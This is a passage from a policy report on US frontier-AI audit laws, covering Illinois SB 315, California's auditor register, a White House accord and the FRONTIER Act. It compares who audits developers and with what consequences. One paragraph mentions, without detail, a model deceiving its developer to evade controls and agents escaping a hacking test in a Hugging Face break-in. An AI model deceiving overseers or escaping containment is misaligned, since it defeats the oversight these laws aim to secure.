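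The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. A good auditor could use this assessment to reveal that managers ignore the safety team. But the audit provision doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

The act meets some of the conditions for independence that Raji and colleagues wanted. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to see, unredacted, all materials reasonably necessary for the work. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

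The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it has to describe what it removed and why. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. Officials may therefore find it hard to check whether a redaction hides a serious failure.

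Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A bad audit doesn't stop the developer from releasing a model.

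The act's reporting rules might miss an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a network break-in usually injures nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. A developer whose agents escaped from a hacking test could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

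### California's register of auditors

Illinois will need auditors in 2028, but few people have done this work. California prepared for the same problem in September 2026 with two laws. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organizations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such organizations.

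California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors pay a fee and must avoid interests that could impair their independence. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which may remove the auditor from the register.

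Legislators weakened the limits on auditors working for the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months before or after auditing it. The digest of the final law describes only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, along with the general rule on conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to join the company later may have a reason to be lenient.

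Researchers who test products without permission or payment could worry about the word "conduct", since it isn't limited to people who sell audits. Whether they must register depends on what counts as a covered audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2025 version covered an audit only if a state law required it, and defined an auditor as someone who assessed a system "on behalf of a third party". Under those definitions, Buolamwini and Gebru could have done *Gender Shades* without registering, because no law required it and nobody had commissioned it.

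The legislature later rewrote much of the bill, so the 2025 definitions are good evidence of its purpose but don't settle what the final law means. Being a nonprofit may not be enough for an exemption. Another California State Assembly analysis, of a related proposal, counts universities and nonprofits as AI auditors when they act for someone else. A university team might have to register if a regulator engaged it to carry out a compulsory audit, but probably not if it was working on its own initiative.

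SB 53 contains no audit duty, so if the old definition was kept, the register may have little to cover at first. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls the two laws a first step towards audit requirements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Like the Illinois audit, it relies on an outsider to check a company's controls, but a company can leave the accord after an unfavourable audit without paying a fine.

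### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft on AI policy that they later split into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as Illinois's, but its duties increase with the size of the developer.

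| Developer | Finances over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a risk framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organization to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

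The duty on very large developers goes well beyond what Illinois requires. A licensed verifier has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, so a developer could run every test it promised and still fail if the tests were useless. The verifier must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time. By contrast, OpenAI got to comment on METR and Redwood's report about the Hugging Face break-in before it was published.

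The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that was ignored. The developer would still choose its verifier, but only from organizations that had shown they were independent of the AI industry.

The bill's standard for adequate precautions is vague. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average loss is $100 million a year, so a verifier who just multiplied the probability by the damage could pass the model if it were worth billions to its users. Many people would refuse that risk, especially if they got none of the benefit. The probability would also be largely a guess.

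According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Critics of voluntary testing had long demanded such a power. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then order a suspension. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. If the developer challenged an order, the government would have to justify it, so the burden of proof would still fall on the public, not on companies as AI Now wanted.

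### The fight over state laws

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill preserves generally applicable laws and rules for companies that use AI, so New York City's law on employers would probably survive.

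On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version in which federal law would set a minimum and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later. The redraft would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

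The bill had not become law by early December. Democrats won both houses in November, and the new Congress begins in January. If the bill doesn't pass before then, it has to start again, and its sponsors would have to decide whether to reintroduce the July text or the redraft.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Closer tradition | What gets examined | Who examines it | Consequence of a bad result |
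|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, frontier models (revoked) | Capability testing | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | The developer | A report to the government |
| Budget office rules under the order, federal software (replaced) | Accountability | Harm to people's rights | The agency using it | The agency fixes it or stops using it |
| AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Accountability | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Usually the maker | No sale until the system complies; fines |
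| AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable models | Mostly capability testing | Four listed risks and any others the developer identifies | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable; possible fines |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Capability testing | Catastrophic risk | The developer | Publication; fines for breaking the law's rules |
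| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Capability testing | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | An auditor the developer hires | Publication; fines for violations |
| White House accord | Neither clearly | Internal controls | An external auditor | Nothing enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Capability testing | Compliance and, for the largest developers, adequacy | Auditors and licensed verifiers the developer hires | Fines; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

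The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act address the dangerous capabilities that testers study, using institutions that accountability researchers had recommended. Both would penalize a developer for evading its auditor, whereas no company faces a penalty for ending an agreement with an embedded evaluator. Neither would require anyone to measure how a model treats different groups of people.

### How each community judges the result

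People who work on verifying frontier models are mostly pleased with the FRONTIER Act. The auditing organization AVERI called it "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. But AVERI wanted clearer audit provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's reliance on licensed verifiers because they can change their methods as models change. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, also welcomed the bill.

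OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. People who fear audit washing may be suspicious of this support. The company could sincerely want outside checks and also prefer one federal law to many state ones, and the July text offered both. Trahan's redraft would leave stronger state laws in place, so OpenAI's position on it would be better evidence of which it values more.

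Civil rights and privacy advocates have gained less. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, but replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Even with Trahan's changes, the FRONTIER Act would not give a job applicant in Colorado such protections, because it deals only with catastrophic risk.

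<!-- For the editor: no page supplied covers Executive Order 14110 and the budget office rules, the AI Act, the Code of Practice drafts and the objections to them, SB 1047 or the dates of SB 53 and RAISE; these are told from general knowledge and need checking at the primary sources. The White House accord and the AI Act's postponed dates rest on the state-of-AI summary. The final definition of "covered AI audit" in AB 1405 also needs checking. -->
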